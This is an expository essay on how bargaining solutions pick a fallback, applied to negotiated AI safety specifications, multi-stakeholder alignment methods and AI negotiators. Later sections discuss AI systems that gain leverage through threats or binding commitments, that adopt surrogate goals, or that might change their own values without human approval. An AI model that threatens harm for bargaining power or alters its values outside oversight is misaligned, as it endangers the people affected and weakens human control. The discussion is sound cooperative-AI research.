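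Moral philosophers and economists had already argued about whether to count such preferences. In the 1970s Harsanyi proposed leaving out sadism, envy and malice when adding up people's utilities, because he thought utilitarian morality was based on goodwill and couldn't require anyone to help with cruelty. Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, observes that adding up utilities gives no way to distinguish feeding a starving person from indulging a sadist. People usually respond by adding rights, which protect a person whatever others want. Goodin considers this premature and would first try to "launder" the preferences by examining what lies behind them, instead of treating them as a bare ranking of outcomes.

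Cederborg's rule depends more on whom a preference concerns and whether that person consents than on whether the preference is nasty. A boxer can approve of an opponent's wish to hit him, and a gambler can approve of a friend's wish to keep her out of the casino. The rule also counts kind preferences about other people. Some welfare economists would ignore those too, because counting people's concern for others gives extra weight to anyone with many friends.

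Any such filter requires someone to classify preferences, which is harder than it looks. Suppose the residents in the grid example want the operator to pay a fine whenever it causes a blackout. This preference is about the operator, but it doesn't express concern for the operator's well-being, and the operator may not approve of it. Read literally, the rule would ignore this preference and most others for holding people responsible for the harm they do.

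The residents could reply that their preference is really about their own electricity, but a fanatic can describe his wishes in a similar way. The commenter suggested ignoring only preferences for others to suffer. In reply, Cederborg described George, who wants heretics put in whatever situation would make George himself feel the most regret. George doesn't mention suffering, but the heretics may still suffer. A filter based only on wording would miss George's preference, and one based on likely effects would also catch the residents' fine.

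Motives are also hard to check. Cederborg compares two animal rights activists, Todd and Jeff, who both say they oppose all suffering. Todd means it. Jeff believes that everyone would agree with him if they knew the facts, and would want people punished if they learned the facts and still ate meat. The two men would be almost impossible to tell apart in an ordinary political conversation, and treating Todd as if he were Jeff would be unfair. An AI that could predict what each of them would want after reflection might be able to tell them apart, but a committee reading their submissions probably couldn't.

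When the designer rules a preference hostile, this also affects bargaining power, because the party that holds it loses any advantage it would have gained from it. Each party therefore has a reason to describe its opponents' demands as malicious. Cederborg acknowledges that his rule is underspecified and that many borderline cases will be decided arbitrarily. He thinks giving each person some influence over preferences about them is necessary for safety, but not sufficient.

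The filter doesn't fully solve the problem of the empty set either. Cederborg told Dalrymple that giving people this kind of influence would remove the problems with his proposal, but one of Cederborg's later examples suggests otherwise. Two followers of ancient Egyptian religion, Intef and Ahmose, want an AI to restore a ruined temple. The builders of a later temple reused the stones of an earlier one, and both are now in ruins. Intef insists that the AI use the stones to rebuild the earlier temple, while Ahmose insists on the later one. Each would rather have no AI than one that rebuilds the other temple. Neither demand is about another person, so the filter leaves both in place and there is still no Pareto improvement.

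### How much applies to a safety specification

Cederborg's argument is about AIs that would decide humanity's future, or choose the goals of a later AI that would. He doesn't apply it to a limited AI meant to buy time. Another commenter on his 2025 post thought nobody was likely to build the first very capable AI to serve all of humanity, because an AI that follows instructions would be easier to make and its builders would prefer their own goals. Cederborg replied that people could still build the more ambitious kind later. Arbital's entry on CEV also assumes that a more limited AI would come first.

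A safety specification for a grid controller gives a hostile stakeholder much less leverage. Suppose one of ten stakeholders wants to punish a district by cutting its power. On a scale from 0 to 100, the district values the other nine stakeholders' favourite specifications at 80 each, and the hostile one's at 0. With a random dictator, the district's fallback is 72, compared with 80 if nobody were hostile. This loss could affect the bargain, but it won't make the district give up nearly everything.

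The designer can reduce the loss further by restricting the specifications before the bargaining starts. If every permitted specification guarantees the district a basic supply worth at least 60, its fallback rises to 78. This restriction is closer to the rights Goodin wanted to postpone than to his laundering of preferences. Its great practical advantage is that the designer only has to judge what a specification would do, not why anyone wants it. But someone still has to decide how much protection each party gets, and a party that wants a stricter or looser minimum will see that decision as part of the negotiation.

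The veto carries over more directly. One group might refuse any controller that could cut power to places of worship, while another refuses any controller that exempts them. If both would rather have no AI than give way, and the designer requires everyone's consent, they won't reach an agreement. Bob's particular objection is less likely to come up, since few people would think a grid controller was deciding the fate of the world. Failing to agree would also be more tolerable, because engineers can go on running the grid by hand.

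Dalrymple's plans fall between these cases. *A list of core AI safety problems* proposes keeping very capable AI contained and using it only to produce plans for limited tasks over limited periods, such as supplying clean water or preventing a catastrophe. If these limits worked, and the plans also respected people's natural boundaries as the proposal requires, they would rule out the hell in Yudkowsky's example. But Dalrymple introduced the random dictator for plans that would affect all citizens, and a plan to prevent a global catastrophe could determine who keeps access to powerful AI. A hostile citizen's leverage would then depend on the worst plan that the limits still allowed.

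## The worst case as the fallback

With a random dictator as the fallback, each party's bargaining position depends on what the possible dictators want. A designer could instead set each party's fallback at the worst outcome it could suffer, whether or not anybody wants that outcome. In the grid-controller example, this puts the fallback at (0, 0) and the Nash solution at the compromise, (80, 60).

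### Three baselines that sound alike

People may have any of these in mind when they talk about a worst case:

- **Each party's own worst outcome.** The designer finds the lowest utility available to each party separately. As Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out, no single option has to produce all of these at once. The grid operator gets 0 only under the residents' favourite specification, which gives the residents 100, so no specification gives both sides 0.
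- **One outcome that is terrible for everybody.** The economists Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura used this baseline in *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (1979). They wanted a rule for ranking states of society, and derived from a few axioms that it should multiply people's gains over one state that is among the worst imaginable for all of them.
- **The security level.** This is the most a party can guarantee itself whatever the others do. If the residents own generators, they can keep their heating on however badly the operator behaves, so their security level is higher than their worst outcome.

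The security level favours parties that are already well equipped, and to calculate it the designer has to know what the parties could do to each other. A worst-case fallback uses each party's own worst outcome instead. Like the random dictator, it ignores what the parties already hold and doesn't require a forecast of what they would do if talks failed.

Using the worst case as the fallback also prevents the deadlock that fanatics can cause under a status quo fallback. No outcome can be worse for a party than its own worst case, so there is always something to bargain over. This fallback also tends to favour compromises. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, three options are worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) to the two parties. With the worst case as the fallback, the Nash solution is the middle option for any bargaining weight between 0.3 and 0.7.

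As with any fallback other than the status quo, though, a party can end up worse off than it is now.

### An outcome nobody would choose

Suppose somebody points out that a badly designed controller could leave homes without heating for weeks in midwinter. That outcome would be worth 0 to the operator and −200 to the residents. Neither side would choose it, since both could do better, and the Pareto frontier doesn't change. But the fallback becomes (0, −200), and the agreement moves in the operator's favour.

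| Residents' worst outcome | Nash solution | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (80, 60) | (66.7, 66.7) |
| −180 | (80, 60) | (82.8, 51.7) |
| −200 | (83.3, 50) | (83.3, 50) |
| −300 | (100, 0) | (85.7, 42.9) |
| −1,000 | (100, 0) | (92.9, 21.4) |

At −300, the Nash solution is the operator's favourite specification. The residents lose all 60 of their points because of a disaster that neither specification would cause. Kaneko and Nakamura's baseline doesn't change this, because the winter blackout is also the single worst outcome for both sides.

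The Nash formula depends on proportional changes in the parties' gains. Moving from (80, 60) to (81, 57) gives the operator one more point and the residents three fewer. When the fallback is (0, 0), the operator's gain rises by 1.25% and the residents' falls by 5%, so the product shrinks. When the fallback is the worst case and the residents' worst outcome is −200, their gain at (80, 60) is 260 points. Losing three points reduces it by only 1.15%, so the product grows.

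If every party has a very bad worst outcome, the pattern becomes simple. Let party *i*'s worst outcome be worth −*D<sub>i</sub>*. Maximising the product of the gains is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms, and when *D<sub>i</sub>* is large,

$$\log(u_i + D_i) \approx \log D_i + \frac{u_i}{D_i}$$

The formula then behaves like a weighted sum in which each party's points count in inverse proportion to how far it could fall, so a party that could fall twice as far has half the weight. If people face a catastrophe, their preferences about the details of the agreement get little weight, because avoiding the catastrophe already counts as a large gain for them.

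The solution also depends on how the disaster would affect the other side. If the winter blackout also ruined the operator's equipment and was worth −100 to it, the solution would return to (80, 60). A law that made the operator pay for the damage could have the same effect.

These faults are serious because a safety specification is meant to prevent catastrophes. The residents get 60 points if they say their worst outcome is worth −150 and nothing if they say it is worth −300, which rewards them for playing down the danger they face. The result also depends on which outcomes the designers think of. If they consider a blackout lasting weeks, somebody can suggest one lasting months, or a failure that spreads to hospitals and water supplies. If there is no limit to how bad the residents' outcomes can get, they have no worst outcome and the fallback isn't defined.

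Hostile stakeholders are a problem here too. In the earlier example, there is one fanatic among 100 people, and an AI could create a hell worth −100 to each of the others. With a random dictator as the fallback, the fanatic gets 3% of the world's resources. With the worst case as the fallback, he gets all of them, because the others' fallback is now hell itself rather than a 1% chance of it. A greedy person with no wish for hell would also get everything, as long as the AI could create a hell for the others and nothing worse than poverty could happen to him.

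### Capping the losses

The designer could set a floor under the fallback. If anything below −100 counts as −100, the grid agreement stays at (80, 60) no matter how bad the winter blackout is. Any floor above −180 works equally well in this example.

The floor should apply only to the fallback. Suppose a specification is normally worth 60 to the residents but carries a 1% chance of a disaster worth −1,000. Its expected utility is 49.4. If the designer also applies a floor of −100 when scoring the specification, the figure rises to 58.4, which leaves out most of the risk.

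Capping assumes someone can say at what point further losses should stop affecting the bargain. Since utility scales are arbitrary, a floor of −100 means nothing until it is tied to an actual outcome, such as a day without power. Each party will want a high floor for itself and a low one for the other side, so they will have to negotiate the floors too.

### Rescaling each party's range

Another common suggestion is to set every party's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 100. This does not change the Nash solution, which does not depend on the choice of scale. *FairFRESH* (2026), which describes a system that recommends food to households, compares the Nash solution with a rule that adds utilities.

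One of its examples has two members and two foods, A and B. The first member values A at 0.1 and B at 0.3, and the second values A at 0.2 and B at 0.5. If each member gets one food, the sum of their values is largest when the first member gets A. If the first member doubles all its numbers, the sum is largest when it gets B. The Nash product is largest when the first member gets B, with or without the doubling.

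In the grid example, rescaling makes the fault harder to see. With the winter blackout included, the residents' range runs from −200 to 100, so three old points become one new point. The Nash solution of (83.3, 50) becomes (83.3, 83.3) on the new scale. The new scores look equal, although the residents have lost 10 of their original points because of an outcome that will never happen.

Rescaling does change the result when the designer adds up utilities, but it introduces the same fault. On the original scale, the compromise totals 140 and the operator's favourite totals 100, but on the new scale they tie at 166.7. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find a similar effect when they equalise the spread of the utilities instead of the range. In their grant example, including the rat experiments shrinks the differences between the serious applications under the theory that gives weight to animals. Both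 methods assume that the distance between extremes should count equally for every party, even if one party's extremes run from inconvenience to comfort and another's from death to comfort.

Looking for each party's worst outcome only on the Pareto frontier kept the rat experiments from affecting the Nash solution. It also returns the grid's fallback to (0, 0), but only if the disaster benefits nobody. Suppose leaving out a safeguard saves the operator a little money, so a specification leading to the blackout is worth 101 to the operator and −200 to the residents. This specification is on the frontier because no other gives the operator as much. The fallback drops to (0, −200) again, and the agreement moves back to (83.3, 50). Companies often take risks to save a little money, so a frontier-only rule would probably fail in many of the cases that matter for AI safety. A party could also deliberately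 create a bad outcome to worsen the other side's fallback.

A designer could avoid utilities by using the method in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, in which each party states only the direction it would most like to move from the current proposal. Stretching a party's utility scale, even unevenly, doesn't change the result, so it makes no difference whether the residents rate the blackout at −200 or −2,000. The method is meant for cases where parties exaggerate or a mediator models their utilities badly. But it can give equal weight to the preferences of a party that would be slightly inconvenienced and one that would be ruined.

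### Zero as a fallback in machine learning

Researchers often use a bargaining formula to train AI systems for several people or goals at once. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) observes that a designer has to specify the fallback but "usually leaves [it] implicit". In many cases the fallback is zero, and what zero means depends on how the researchers defined utility.

Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, adapted a standard way of training language models. Normally, people compare pairs of answers, a program learns a single reward score from their choices, and the model learns to give answers that score highly. A single score can fail when people disagree. Suppose half of them value three answers at 1, 0 and 0.9, and the other half at 0, 1 and 0.9. The pooled comparisons are evenly split, so all three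 answers get the same score and the model could pick any of them. A random pick is worth 0.63 on average. If the program learns a separate score for each group, it can find the third answer, which is worth 0.9 to everyone.

Zhong and colleagues use the Nash formula to combine the parties' separate rewards. For each prompt, they subtract from each party's reward the reward that party gives to its own worst possible answer. They say this stops any party from dominating and is easy to compute, and they mention a reference model's reward as an alternative. They describe the zero point as a person's worst outcome or the least she would accept, but the two can be far apart. They also assume that rewards are bounded, which rules out unlimited losses. Their results are theorems about how much data the method needs, and don't test whether people find the worst-answer fallback fair.

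A later version, retitled *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, no longer uses the worst answer as the fallback. It adds the same constant to every party's reward, large enough to make all the values positive, and multiplies the results. People's comparisons reveal only the differences between rewards, so no amount of comparison data can show what the constant should be. The paper acknowledges that different constants may lead to different policies. Suppose one policy gives two parties rewards of 0.8 and −0.8, and another gives them −0.2 each. The second policy has the larger product with a constant of 1.1 (0.81 against 0.57), but the first does with a constant of 3 (8.36 against 7.84).

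Zero has a clearer meaning in Blair and Larson (2025), *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*. They represent each person with a language model prompted with that person's opinion, and treat the probability that the model generates a statement as the person's utility. The fallback is then a statement the model would never generate. They also use the logarithm of this probability, which has no lower bound. They don't use it in the Nash product, because that requires nonnegative utilities.

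In a small artificial test with 81 possible statements, Blair and Larson gave every group a share of the probability equal to its share of the people. No group could use its share to do better for all its members than the Nash lottery did. The statement with the largest total utility became much easier for groups to beat as opinions grew more polarised. But a low probability could mean that someone finds a statement monstrous or just oddly worded. Blair and Larson also found a fairly low correlation between the models' scores and 42 people's ratings of statements about abortion.

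*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) bases its methods on welfare functions defined only for positive values, so zero is an implicit floor. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) studies agents that learn to cooperate in simulated games. It multiplies the agents' returns together after adding 5 to each in one game and nothing in the others, so the fallback is −5 in that game and 0 in the rest.

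That study uses the product to choose between training methods. In a game where agents harvest apples but someone must clean the river, the method with the highest total return produced 1,405 apples and a Nash welfare of 65. The method chosen for its Nash welfare produced 1,353 apples and a Nash welfare of 270, because it shared almost the same harvest much more evenly. In another harvesting game, the method chosen for its Nash welfare made the agents equal by reducing production to the level of an ordinary learning method.

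A scoring scale can also cap losses unintentionally. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) have an AI judge rate from 1 to 10 how well a travel plan serves each traveller. They rescale the ratings to between 0 and 1 and take a weighted sum. This isn't a Nash method, but a plan that spoils someone's holiday and one that puts her in danger could still both get the lowest score. In experiments on the weights, they rewrote 60 plans in 55 ways each without changing the content. When the judge chose the weights as it scored, changes in the weights moved the scores of plans for eight people by 14% of a standard deviation on average. They therefore fix the weights before the judge sees any plan. A designer could similarly fix the list of outcomes that count towards the worst case before the parties propose specifications.

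### Zero can also mean no change

Some methods treat training goals, rather than people, as the bargainers, and their fallbacks are closer to a status quo. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) describes a 2022 method by Navon and colleagues in which each task bargains over the next small change to a model. If the tasks don't agree, the model stays as it is, so the fallback is zero. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) first lets the goals compete until they reach an equilibrium and then looks for changes that improve on it for every goal.

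Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, tested Navon's method and eight others on language models that were learning to answer mathematics questions accurately, briefly and clearly. On one small model, Navon's method made the answers shorter and clearer but less accurate, as did almost all the others. On a slightly larger and newer model, it improved all three. Accuracy could not have fallen if every step had left each goal no worse off. But a program can only estimate the effect of each step, and the fallback moves with the model, so after a small loss on one goal, the next bargain starts from that lower level.

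## Threats made to shift the fallback

In the first grid example, the hospitals and the factories share 10 points, and fallbacks of 2 and 4 lead them to agree on 4 and 6. Suppose the factories threaten to leave the shared grid, which would lower the hospitals' fallback to 0 and the factories' to 3. The agreement then becomes 3.5 and 6.5. The factories gain half a point by threatening an action that they never take and wouldn't want to take.

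### Nash's model of threats

The Nash solution takes the fallback as given. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash extended it to situations where the parties can make threats. The model has three steps:

1. Each side commits to what it will do if the talks fail. This can be a random choice between several actions.
2. The two commitments together determine the fallback.
3. The two sides apply the Nash solution from that fallback.

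The model is easiest to solve when the sides can pay each other, so that they divide a total *T*. The first side then gets half of *T* + *d*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>2</sub>, as before. No threat changes *T*, because *T* is the most the two sides can produce by working together. The first side therefore wants the difference *d*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>2</sub> to be as large as possible, and the second side wants it to be as small as possible. Choosing threats is a contest in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Such a contest has a value *v*, which is the difference that results when both sides play it as well as they can. The division is

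$$x_1 = \frac{T + v}{2}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{T - v}{2}$$

*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) illustrates this with two hot-dog vendors in a beach town. One vendor, Carl, makes $3 on each customer, and the other, Dora, makes $1. Each day there are 200 customers at the beach and 80 at the airport. If both vendors go to the same place, they split the customers there equally. The table gives Carl's profit, Dora's profit and the difference.

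| | Dora at the airport | Dora at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| **Carl at the airport** | 120, 40 (difference 80) | 240, 200 (difference 40) |
| **Carl at the beach** | 600, 80 (difference 520) | 300, 100 (difference 200) |

The largest total is $680, with Carl at the beach and Dora at the airport. If they don't cooperate, Carl increases the difference between his earnings and Dora's by going to the beach, whatever she does, and Dora reduces it by going there too. So *v* is 200, and the division is $440 for Carl and $240 for Dora. Dora earns only $80 at the airport, so Carl pays her $160 to stay there. If they couldn't pay each other, the Nash solution from the same fallback would be to toss a coin each day for who gets the beach. Carl would then earn $420 on average and Dora $140.

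These threats are mild because each vendor would go to the beach anyway without a deal. The model also allows threats that a party would regret carrying out. It must therefore assume that commitments are binding, since a party that has failed to get what it wanted gains nothing by hurting both itself and the other side.

### The coco value

Kalai and Kalai reach the same division by splitting the game into two parts. If *A* and *B* are the two players' payoffs in any cell of the table, then

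$$(A, B) = \left(\frac{A-B}{2}, \frac{B-A}{2}\right) + \left(\frac{A+B}{2}, \frac{A+B}{2}\right)$$

In the competitive part, on the left, whatever one player wins the other loses, while in the cooperative part both players get the same. A player's "coco value" (short for cooperative-competitive) is what they get when the two play the competitive part against each other, plus the most they can get from the cooperative part. For the vendors, the competitive part gives Carl 100 and Dora −100, and the cooperative part gives each of them 340, so Carl's coco value is 440 and Dora's is 240.

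*Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2013) shows that the solutions proposed by Nash, Harsanyi, Raiffa and Selten, which all take threats into account, coincide when two players know the game and can pay each other. So a designer can't avoid rewarding threats by switching from one of these solutions to another.

Kalai and Kalai also derive the value from five axioms. The players must share the largest possible total, and a player who gets more than the other in every cell must end up with more. Adding a fixed sum to a player's payoffs must add that sum to the player's share. Adding an option that only mixes existing ones must make no difference. Finally, giving a player an extra option must never reduce that player's share. They defend this last axiom by arguing that an arbitrator should encourage players to reveal all their options, because that helps to find the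 largest total. They say the value doesn't apply in some cases, such as when players can't make binding agreements or care about risk as well as average earnings.

### Paid not to do harm

A negotiator can also gain by revealing an option that only does damage. Suppose Dora discovers that she could start a rumour about food poisoning that would stop all hot-dog sales in town. Both vendors would then earn nothing without a deal, so the difference between their fallbacks would be 0 and each would get $340 from the deal. Dora gains $100 because the rumour would cost Carl $300 and her only $100, compared with both going to the beach. In general, if carrying out a threat would cost its maker *c* and the other side *h*, making the threat raises the maker's share by (*h* − *c*)/2, as long as the other side doesn't change its own threat.

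*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, a post by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor, considers what happens if you gain access to an action that you don't care about but the other side would pay $1,000 to avoid. The coco value gives you $500 for not taking it, so you would spend up to $500 to acquire it. Everyone therefore has a reason to invent worse and worse ways to hurt the others, even though nobody expects to use them.

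If both sides develop threats to improve their bargaining positions, they may gain nothing. When each can do $1,000 of harm to the other at no cost to itself, the threats cancel and the division is the same as if neither had a threat. But both sides have paid to develop the means of harm, which somebody might later use by mistake or in anger. An AI supplier bargaining with a hospital over a specification could have an incentive to build in a way to degrade the hospital's service remotely, so as to gain bargaining power.

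Diffractor blames the axiom that an extra option never hurts, and uses the game of Chicken to show why that axiom should not hold. Two drivers speed towards each other, and whoever swerves loses face. If your car has no steering wheel, a sensible opponent will swerve. Fitting a steering wheel gives you an extra option, but your opponent will then expect you to swerve some of the time, so you do worse.

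The same point undermines the argument for the payment. You might well pay $500 to someone who would otherwise have no choice but to cause you $1,000 of harm, just as you might pay to divert a flood. The axiom implies you should pay at least as much to someone who could easily do something else, even though that person chose the harmful action only because you would pay to prevent it.

### Why a threat might belong in the fallback

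Some commenters on the post defended threat-based fallbacks. One was uneasy about dismissing extreme threats as bluffs that work only because the victim gives in. Under some decision theories, an agent chooses a policy in advance by its overall results, instead of choosing the best action at each moment. Always driving straight in Chicken can be the best policy if opponents know about it and swerve. An agent that follows such a theory may really carry out the threat, so the fallback it produces isn't absurd.

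The same commenter suggested that the fallback should reflect what actually happens when bargaining breaks down. Otherwise, a party may prefer a breakdown to the agreement the formula recommends. But if the parties agree, nobody observes the breakdown, which makes it difficult to use an arms race as the status quo. The commenter tentatively proposed assuming that talks sometimes fail and basing the fallback on what happened when they did.

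These arguments better support a formula meant to predict what parties will agree on than one meant to be fair. If Dora can bind herself to start the rumour, a forecast that ignores this will be wrong. But that doesn't mean a designer should write a rule that gives Dora $340. The philosopher John Rawls denied that dividing things according to threat advantage was a conception of justice.

### Fallbacks that are in equilibrium

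Diffractor's first remedy is to count only what each party would want to do if the talks failed. The fallback should be an equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own action. For Carl and Dora, the equilibrium is that both go to the beach. The rumour has no effect, because Dora would rather earn $100 at the beach than earn nothing.

Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria. In these, the parties may follow a shared random signal, as drivers follow a traffic light, and nobody gains by disobeying it. A computer can find a correlated equilibrium quickly, while Nash equilibria can be very hard to find. Any mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, which makes the set of possible fallbacks easier to work with.

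But a game can have many equilibria. Suppose Dora commits to a more specific plan: she goes to the beach and, only if Carl comes too, starts a rumour that ruins trade there. Given this plan, Carl's best choice is the airport, and given that he is there, Dora can't do better than her plan. This equilibrium gives them $240 and $200, so it leads to a division of $360 and $320. Both going to the beach is still an equilibrium and still leads to $440 and $240. Somebody has to pick one of these fallbacks, or a mixture of them. A stricter definition of equilibrium would exclude Dora's plan, because she wouldn't want to start the rumour if Carl did turn up. But in Chicken, where either driver could be the one who swerves, a stricter definition of that kind doesn't determine which one does.

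An equilibrium can also include harmful actions. In the $1,000 example, the owner of the harmful action doesn't care whether he takes it, so taking it is one of his best choices. Someone who sincerely wants to hurt others would do so even if it didn't affect the bargain. A commenter added that parties would have an extra reason to change their own preferences before the talks to get a better equilibrium, but admitted that this objection was weak because threat-based formulas don't reward honesty either.

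With more than two parties, the designer also has to decide what a group could achieve without the others. That depends on whether the others unite against the group, split into factions or ignore one another, and each assumption gives different shares.

### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed another solution, the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value. A coin toss decides which party commits first. The second party then does what is best for itself in reply, so it can't make threats, but the first party can compensate it for doing something else.

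If Carl goes first, he commits to the beach. The most Dora could then earn on her own is $100, by joining him. She would earn $80 at the airport, so he pays her another $20 to go there and keeps $580. If Dora goes first, she commits to the beach. Carl could earn $300 by joining her, but together they would earn $440 if he went to the airport. She can therefore offer to bring his earnings there up to $300 and keep $140. Carl then suggests the $680 arrangement, with him at the beach and her at the airport, guarantees her the same $140 and keeps $540. Averaging over the coin toss gives Carl $560 and Dora $120.

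The table compares the three approaches when Dora has different ways to do harm.

| Dora's extra option | Coco value | Equilibrium fallback | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 440 and 240 | 440 and 240 | 560 and 120 |
| Stop all sales in town | 340 and 340 | 440 and 240 | 560 and 120 |
| Go to the beach, and ruin trade there if Carl comes | 360 and 320 | Between 440 and 240, and 360 and 320 | 530 and 150 |

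Stopping all sales doesn't help Dora under the ROSE value, because it destroys the earnings she was hoping to share. More generally, a button that destroys another party's utility no matter what that party does has no effect on the result. But the conditional threat still works to some extent, since it makes every reply bad for Carl except the one Dora wants, a weakness Diffractor acknowledged. The ROSE value still improves on the coco value, because the reward for a conditional threat depends on what the threatener can gain from it and doesn't keep growing with the damage the threat would do.

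Resistance to threats also has a drawback. Even without the rumour, the ROSE value gives Dora only half as much as the coco value does. It pays her little more than her own lost earnings and gives her hardly any credit for the $300 that her presence at the beach would cost Carl, although she would go there for ordinary reasons. Similarly, a baker with a loaf he can't use himself gets about a cent for it, however hungry the customer is, so he has to agree on a price before he buys the flour.

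Diffractor also applied the idea to bargaining without payments. An agreement qualifies if both sides fall equally short of the best they could get without pushing the other below its fallback. To compare the shortfalls, we convert one side's points into the other's at the rate of exchange along the Pareto frontier at that agreement. In the grid operator example, three agreements qualify when the fallback is (0, 0): (50, 75), (80, 60) and (83.3, 50). All three are at least as good for both sides as tossing a coin to decide who dictates the outcome, which is worth (50, 50). The winter blackout worth −200 to the residents changes none of them, because it doesn't raise the most the operator could get.

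But the Nash solution gives the same three agreements when the fallback is, in turn, the moratorium, the worst case and the existing system. So the ROSE value removes the effect of the blackout but leaves the parties with much the same choice that the fallback was supposed to settle. Diffractor suggested further rounds of bargaining over which agreement to adopt, each starting from a better fallback than the last, but hadn't proved that this would work for more than two parties.

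### Refusing unfair offers

A party gains nothing from a threat if the victim won't give in. The simplest policy is to refuse every offer that is worse than fair, but then two parties with slightly different ideas of fairness will never agree. Yudkowsky proposed refusing unfair offers only some of the time. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing $100, Bob thinks an equal split is fair, and Alice offers him $40. If he accepts with a probability just below five-sixths, she gets slightly less than $50 on average, so she would have done better to offer him half. They still reach a deal most of the time, and Bob gets about $33 on average.

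*Cooperative Oracles* turns this into a general procedure. Each player describes the set of outcomes in which she doesn't feel exploited, and the players choose a Pareto-optimal outcome from those in every set. If each player's set meets certain mathematical conditions, the sets always have at least one outcome in common.

One example is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating but both lose if neither cooperates. Full cooperation is worth 1 to each player, and no cooperation is worth 0. Each player thinks it would be fair if she cooperated only 90% of the time while the other always did, which would be worth 1.1 to her and 0.8 to the other player. For every unit she falls short of 1.1, she insists that the other player get 0.1 less than 0.8. They both end up with about 0.77, so they lose almost a quarter of the value of full cooperation because of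 their self-serving ideas of fairness.

In the $1,000 example, a victim who thinks the fair payment is zero will pay nothing, so anyone who knows this has no reason to acquire the ability to harm them. But if someone has already acquired it and committed to using it, the victim suffers the harm. If both drivers in Chicken refuse to give in to threats, and each regards the other's driving straight as a threat, they crash.

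The policy also depends on recognising threats. A driver who never gives in to reckless drivers will still swerve to avoid a boulder, so a reckless driver has a reason to seem as unable to swerve as a boulder. A company could do this by handing the decision to an automatic system and claiming that nobody can change it. If parties whose offers keep being refused revise their idea of fairness to reach more agreements, others can exploit them by being stubborn, but if they never revise it, they may keep losing value forever.

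### Making threats less harmful

Another approach, called a safe Pareto improvement, tries to reduce the damage when talks fail without changing anyone's bargaining power. It is a change to how parties bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, made it the subject of a 2026 research agenda.

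A surrogate goal is an artificial goal added to an AI to redirect threats away from what its owners value. Suppose a hospital's AI negotiator expects threats to cut the hospital's power. Its designers give it the added goal of keeping a worthless coin from being melted, and make it just as likely to concede to a threat against the coin as to a comparable threat against the power supply. If melting the coin is cheaper than cutting the power, the threatener will prefer to threaten the coin and will demand about as much as before. If the talks fail and the threatener carries out the threat, the coin is melted and the patients are unharmed.

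The parties can also agree on a less destructive fallback. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, by Macé and colleagues, describes two countries that dispute a territory worth 100. A war would do 50 in damage to each country. They make the same demands they would have made otherwise, but commit in advance to replace war with something better for both if those demands are incompatible. For example, they could hold a lottery in which each country's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

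This works only if the countries don't change their demands when the fallback improves. Under the Nash solution, a new fallback usually means a new division, so each side has a reason to argue about the replacement. Macé and colleagues explain a result from 2024 that partly solves this problem. If the parties can read each other's decision procedures and commit at the same time, they can use programs that guarantee each of them at least what it would get in its worst efficient agreement. In the territorial dispute, that means at least 0 for each country instead of −50. The parties needn't agree on what is fair, but the result assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that their beliefs about each other meet some mild conditions.

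The Center on Long-Term Risk points to several remaining problems:

- There are usually many possible improvements, and the parties may fail to settle on the same one.
- A party may demand more because it knows that a clash will be less costly, much as insured people may take more risks. The others will take part only if they expect this not to happen.
- A surrogate goal may work only if the AI adopts it before making any other commitments about bargaining.
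- Developers could rule the method out by accident. If they forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war kills the humans, it can no longer adopt a surrogate goal.

Surrogate goals don't stop anyone from profiting from threats. The party making the $1,000 threat still collects $500, and the method only reduces the harm if the payment doesn't arrive. The Center regards this as an advantage, because lowering one party's demands would make that party easier to exploit, and raising them would make conflict more likely.

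### AIs that bargain over a successor

In Nash's model, both sides work out the best threats, make compatible demands and never carry the threats out. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, June 2026) drops the assumption that bargaining will go this smoothly. DiGiovanni lists the content of the model spec for a jointly trained successor as one thing AIs could bargain over. A model spec describes how an AI should behave, usually in ordinary prose. It is therefore looser than a specification that a verifier could check, but it raises the same question of whose preferences count.

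The model has two phases. In the first, each AI can commit itself to rules for the later bargaining, learn or avoid learning the other's commitments, or spend time preparing. The second phase begins when each AI knows the other's complete program for bargaining. The AIs then report their demands and what they will do if the talks fail. If the demands are compatible, they divide the resource. If they have locked in incompatible demands, each does what it said it would, which could mean leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict.

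A program can respond to the other side's program. For example, an AI might demand everything if it can prove that the other side will eventually give in, and otherwise fight unless it gets at least half. An AI might also avoid learning about the other side's commitments, because a threat is less useful against someone who won't hear about it in time, but this is dangerous if both sides do it.

Commitments can clash even when both AIs would rather avoid a fight. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may commit to the demand before learning of the other's. Promising to back down if their demands clash might not help, because the other AI could exploit the promise by demanding more.

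DiGiovanni simplifies by considering only two AIs, assuming that all their commitments are credible, and leaving out the choices of their human developers. Those choices could matter a great deal for a negotiated specification. If developers require their AIs to use an agreed formula and a fallback that neither AI can affect, much of the first phase loses its purpose.

### Which fallbacks a party can manipulate

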